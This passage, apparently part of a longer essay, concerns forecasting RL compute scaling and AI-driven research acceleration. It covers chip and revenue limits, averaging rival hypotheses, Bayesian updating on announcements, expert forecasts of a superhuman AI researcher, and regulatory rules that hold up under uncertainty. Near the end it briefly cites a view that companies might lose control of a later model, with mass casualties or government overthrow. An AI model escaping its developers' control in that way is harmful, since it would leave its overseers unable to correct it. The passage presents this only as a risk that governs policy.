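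A model could avoid this by giving RL its own term, as Shen and colleagues did for chess. It would then need a starting amount of RL compute, a growth rate and a slope for each developer. Companies haven't published any of these for their frontier models, so the forecaster would have to guess three numbers instead of one. That is still an improvement if it makes people state their guesses, but the model's output will be no more certain than those guesses.

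### Bounds from money, chips and power

A forecaster can rule out some forecasts without understanding RL, because they would require more chips or electricity than exist. Ord did this for his millionfold increase, starting from the 200,000 chips that xAI used for Grok 4. The company would have to replace each chip with five new data centres, with 200,000 chips apiece, and then use five years of the world's electricity to train the model.

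The same approach gives an upper limit for a single RL run. If one company used the world's entire supply of about 20 million H100 equivalents for 90 days at 10% utilisation, its run would reach about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $86 billion.

A developer now at 10^26 FLOP could therefore scale up about 150-fold before running out of chips, even if nobody makes more. At fourfold growth a year, that would take over three and a half years. The chip limit rules out Ord's millionfold increase but does little to narrow a two-year forecast.

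Money is a softer limit, because companies' budgets grow with their revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This acceleration may come largely from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic supplies a fifth of the total, the total grows 4.8-fold. When Anthropic supplies half, the total grows 6.75-fold, even though neither company is growing faster than before. A budget forecast then depends on whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year at its new size.

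These limits apply to compute, not ability. Anthropic's 2026 models show how much a company can improve its models while using far less compute than the limits allow.

### Keeping rival hypotheses apart

Averaging two theories can mislead a forecaster who can't decide between them. As an illustration, suppose the largest RL run today uses 10^26 FLOP, and a forecaster wants to predict whether a run will exceed 10^27 FLOP in two years. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that RL compute grows fourfold a year and a 40% chance that it only doubles.

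| Method | RL compute after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Fourfold growth | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Twofold growth | 4 × 10^26 |
| Geometric average of the growth rates, 3.03-fold a year | 9.2 × 10^26 |
| Arithmetic average of the growth rates, 3.2-fold a year | 1.02 × 10^27 |
| Weighted average of the two results | 1.12 × 10^27 |

The geometric average is a natural choice for growth rates, and it gives 4^0.6 × 2^0.4 ≈ 3.03. Two years of growth at that rate lead to about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, so the forecast would be "below 10^27", even though the forecaster believes there is a 60% chance of exceeding that level. The other two averages give results above 10^27, so the forecast depends on which average the forecaster uses, a technical choice that has nothing to do with AI.

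None of the averages describes a future the forecaster expects. A regulator who prepares for 9 × 10^26 will prepare for too little if growth is fast and too much if it is slow. The weighted average of the results is useful for some purposes, such as budgeting for inspections whose cost is proportional to compute. For a yes-or-no question about a threshold, the forecaster should work out the answer under each hypothesis and add up the probabilities of the hypotheses where the answer is yes.

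The 60% figure is a little too simple because it treats each growth rate as exact. Suppose instead that the result under each hypothesis could be off by a factor of two in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Fast growth then passes 10^27 FLOP about 75% of the time and slow growth about 9%. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.09, or about 49%, which is still very different from a flat forecast of "below 10^27".

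*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, used several methods side by side to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. It defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about what research to do | July or September 2027 |
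| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The five methods give surprisingly similar dates, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the forecasts are far from independent. Most rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures or both. If METR overestimated the speed-up, or if faster growth in experiment compute caused much of it, several of the dates would shift together.

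The last row has a further problem. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to imply that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match. This is a legitimate way to use new evidence if the model is sound, but such a large surprise is also a reason to doubt the model, and the few simulations that remain may match because of unusual settings. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the model predicted slower progress. They looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

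To weight the hypotheses properly, a forecaster needs at least one that explains the same evidence differently from the others. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their hypothesis and METR's both fit the past year but imply different forecasts for the next, because a company can't keep increasing its spending ever faster.

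Experts' probability estimates differ widely. The November update reports unanimous agreement that the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and it gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely, partly because faster AI research may not help with skills for which data are scarce. Before METR's report, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance. These forecasts use different milestones and dates, so they can't be ranked directly, and they don't show how far experts disagree about RL itself.

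A survey would have to define progress carefully to find that out. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), which describes a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, rejected perplexity as the measure because it misses gains from post-training. The study instead asked experts to imagine a panel that would judge how much economic value each model could produce. A survey on RL scaling could use the same imagined panel and ask, for instance, how much more valuable a model would become with ten times as much RL on the same base model. That would separate disagreement about RL from disagreement about how fast companies will buy chips.

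### Observations that would shift the weights

The weights a forecaster gives to competing hypotheses are only useful if evidence can change them, and it is easy to explain away unwelcome evidence. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down what each hypothesis predicts before the evidence comes in.

In the example above, fast growth started with a weight of 60%. Suppose that within a year a company might announce an RL run of at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The forecaster thinks such an announcement has a 60% chance if growth is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, since companies don't disclose everything. If the announcement comes, the new weight on fast growth is

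(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.82

If a year passes without one, the weight falls to

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.43

Silence from companies is therefore also evidence, though weaker than an announcement, and the more secretive the companies are, the weaker it is. If the chance of an announcement within a year were only 6% under fast growth and 2% under slow growth, a year of silence would lower the probability of fast growth from 60% to 59%.

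In a 2026 post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if the condition in the title were true. Much depends on how the employee survey was worded. Greenblatt asked what question the employees had answered and how long they had spent on it, and urged Anthropic to define the speed-up precisely or stop publishing the survey.

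By October, Anthropic staff reported being 12 times as productive with AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure came largely from informal polls on the company's chat system, in which staff replied with emoji. Tadepalli suspects that people who claim to be 12 times as productive would not claim to be 1,100% more productive, although the two mean the same. A forecaster who had waited for "a figure above 4" without specifying a method of measurement would now have to decide whether such polls count.

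Under Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, the company crosses a threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI is plausibly the cause. People with access to the same internal data can still disagree about whether this has happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

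The best indicators would be ones outsiders can check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) observes that almost nobody can judge METR's evidence, because Anthropic removed the most important parts as trade secrets. Readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement, and trusting it will be easier for people who already expected fast progress. Mowshowitz, for instance, was hardly surprised by the doubling, while METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

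Tadepalli considers the public reaction suspiciously one-sided and points to evidence against self-reinforcing progress. Six months before he wrote, Google's best public model was far behind its rivals', but by late November 2026 the gap had largely closed. If stronger internal models gave Anthropic and OpenAI a self-reinforcing lead, Google should have fallen further behind. He concedes that an internal gap may remain. But anyone who had listed "the leaders pull away" as a sign of self-reinforcing progress should now count Google's recovery as evidence against it, just as they should count METR's report as evidence for it.

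### Rules that do tolerably under every hypothesis

Regulators don't have to agree on the weights if they can find a rule that works acceptably either way. Suppose they are choosing among three rules for advanced models. The figures below are invented, and each combines the harm from dangerous models with the burden on harmless ones.

| Rule | Cost if RL adds dangerous skills with little compute | Cost if it needs a lot |
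|---|---|---|
| High compute threshold | 20 | 1 |
| Low threshold, with cheap first tests | 3 | 4 |
| Low threshold, with government approval for every model | 2 | 12 |

The cheap tests are close to the best choice under both hypotheses, though not the best under either. Let p be the probability that RL adds dangerous skills with little compute. The expected cost is 1 + 19p for the high threshold, 4 − p for the cheap tests and 12 − 10p for universal approval. The tests have the lowest expected cost for any p between 15% and 89%, so a regulator who thinks p is 30% and one who thinks it is 80% can support the same rule.

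The conclusion depends on which hypotheses the table includes. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. If he is right, the loss from cheap tests could be far greater than 3, because companies might pass them and still lose control of a later model. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. People who give such outcomes substantial weight will not find the middle option tolerable, regardless of any calculations about RL scaling.

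Mowshowitz applies a similar test to plans. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. A rule that takes three years to come into force fails on the first count, and an emergency rule that expires after a year fails on the second.

Scheduling reviews in advance makes the choice less final. How often they are needed depends on how fast the forecast goes out of date. As noted earlier, a tenfold margin lasts about two years if each year developers need only a third of the compute they needed the year before for the same ability. If software progress doubles in speed, they need only a ninth, and the margin lasts about one year. A review every three years would be too slow in both cases.

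An annual cycle has already proved too slow for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence for governments first published in January 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by the report's leaders Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, later explained why they had begun to publish shorter updates between annual reports. The AI Futures Project moved to roughly quarterly forecasts in 2026, and its view still changed sharply between the August and November editions.

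Governments can't rewrite laws every quarter, but a law can let a regulator set the numbers and require it to review them on fixed dates. The law can also specify what happens if the regulator does nothing. For example, the compute threshold could fall by a factor of three each year unless the regulator publishes reasons for keeping it. A missed review would then lead to too many tests, which is the less harmful mistake in the table unless p is very low. The regulator could also list in advance the events that would trigger an early review, such as a large RL run on a base model that anyone can download.
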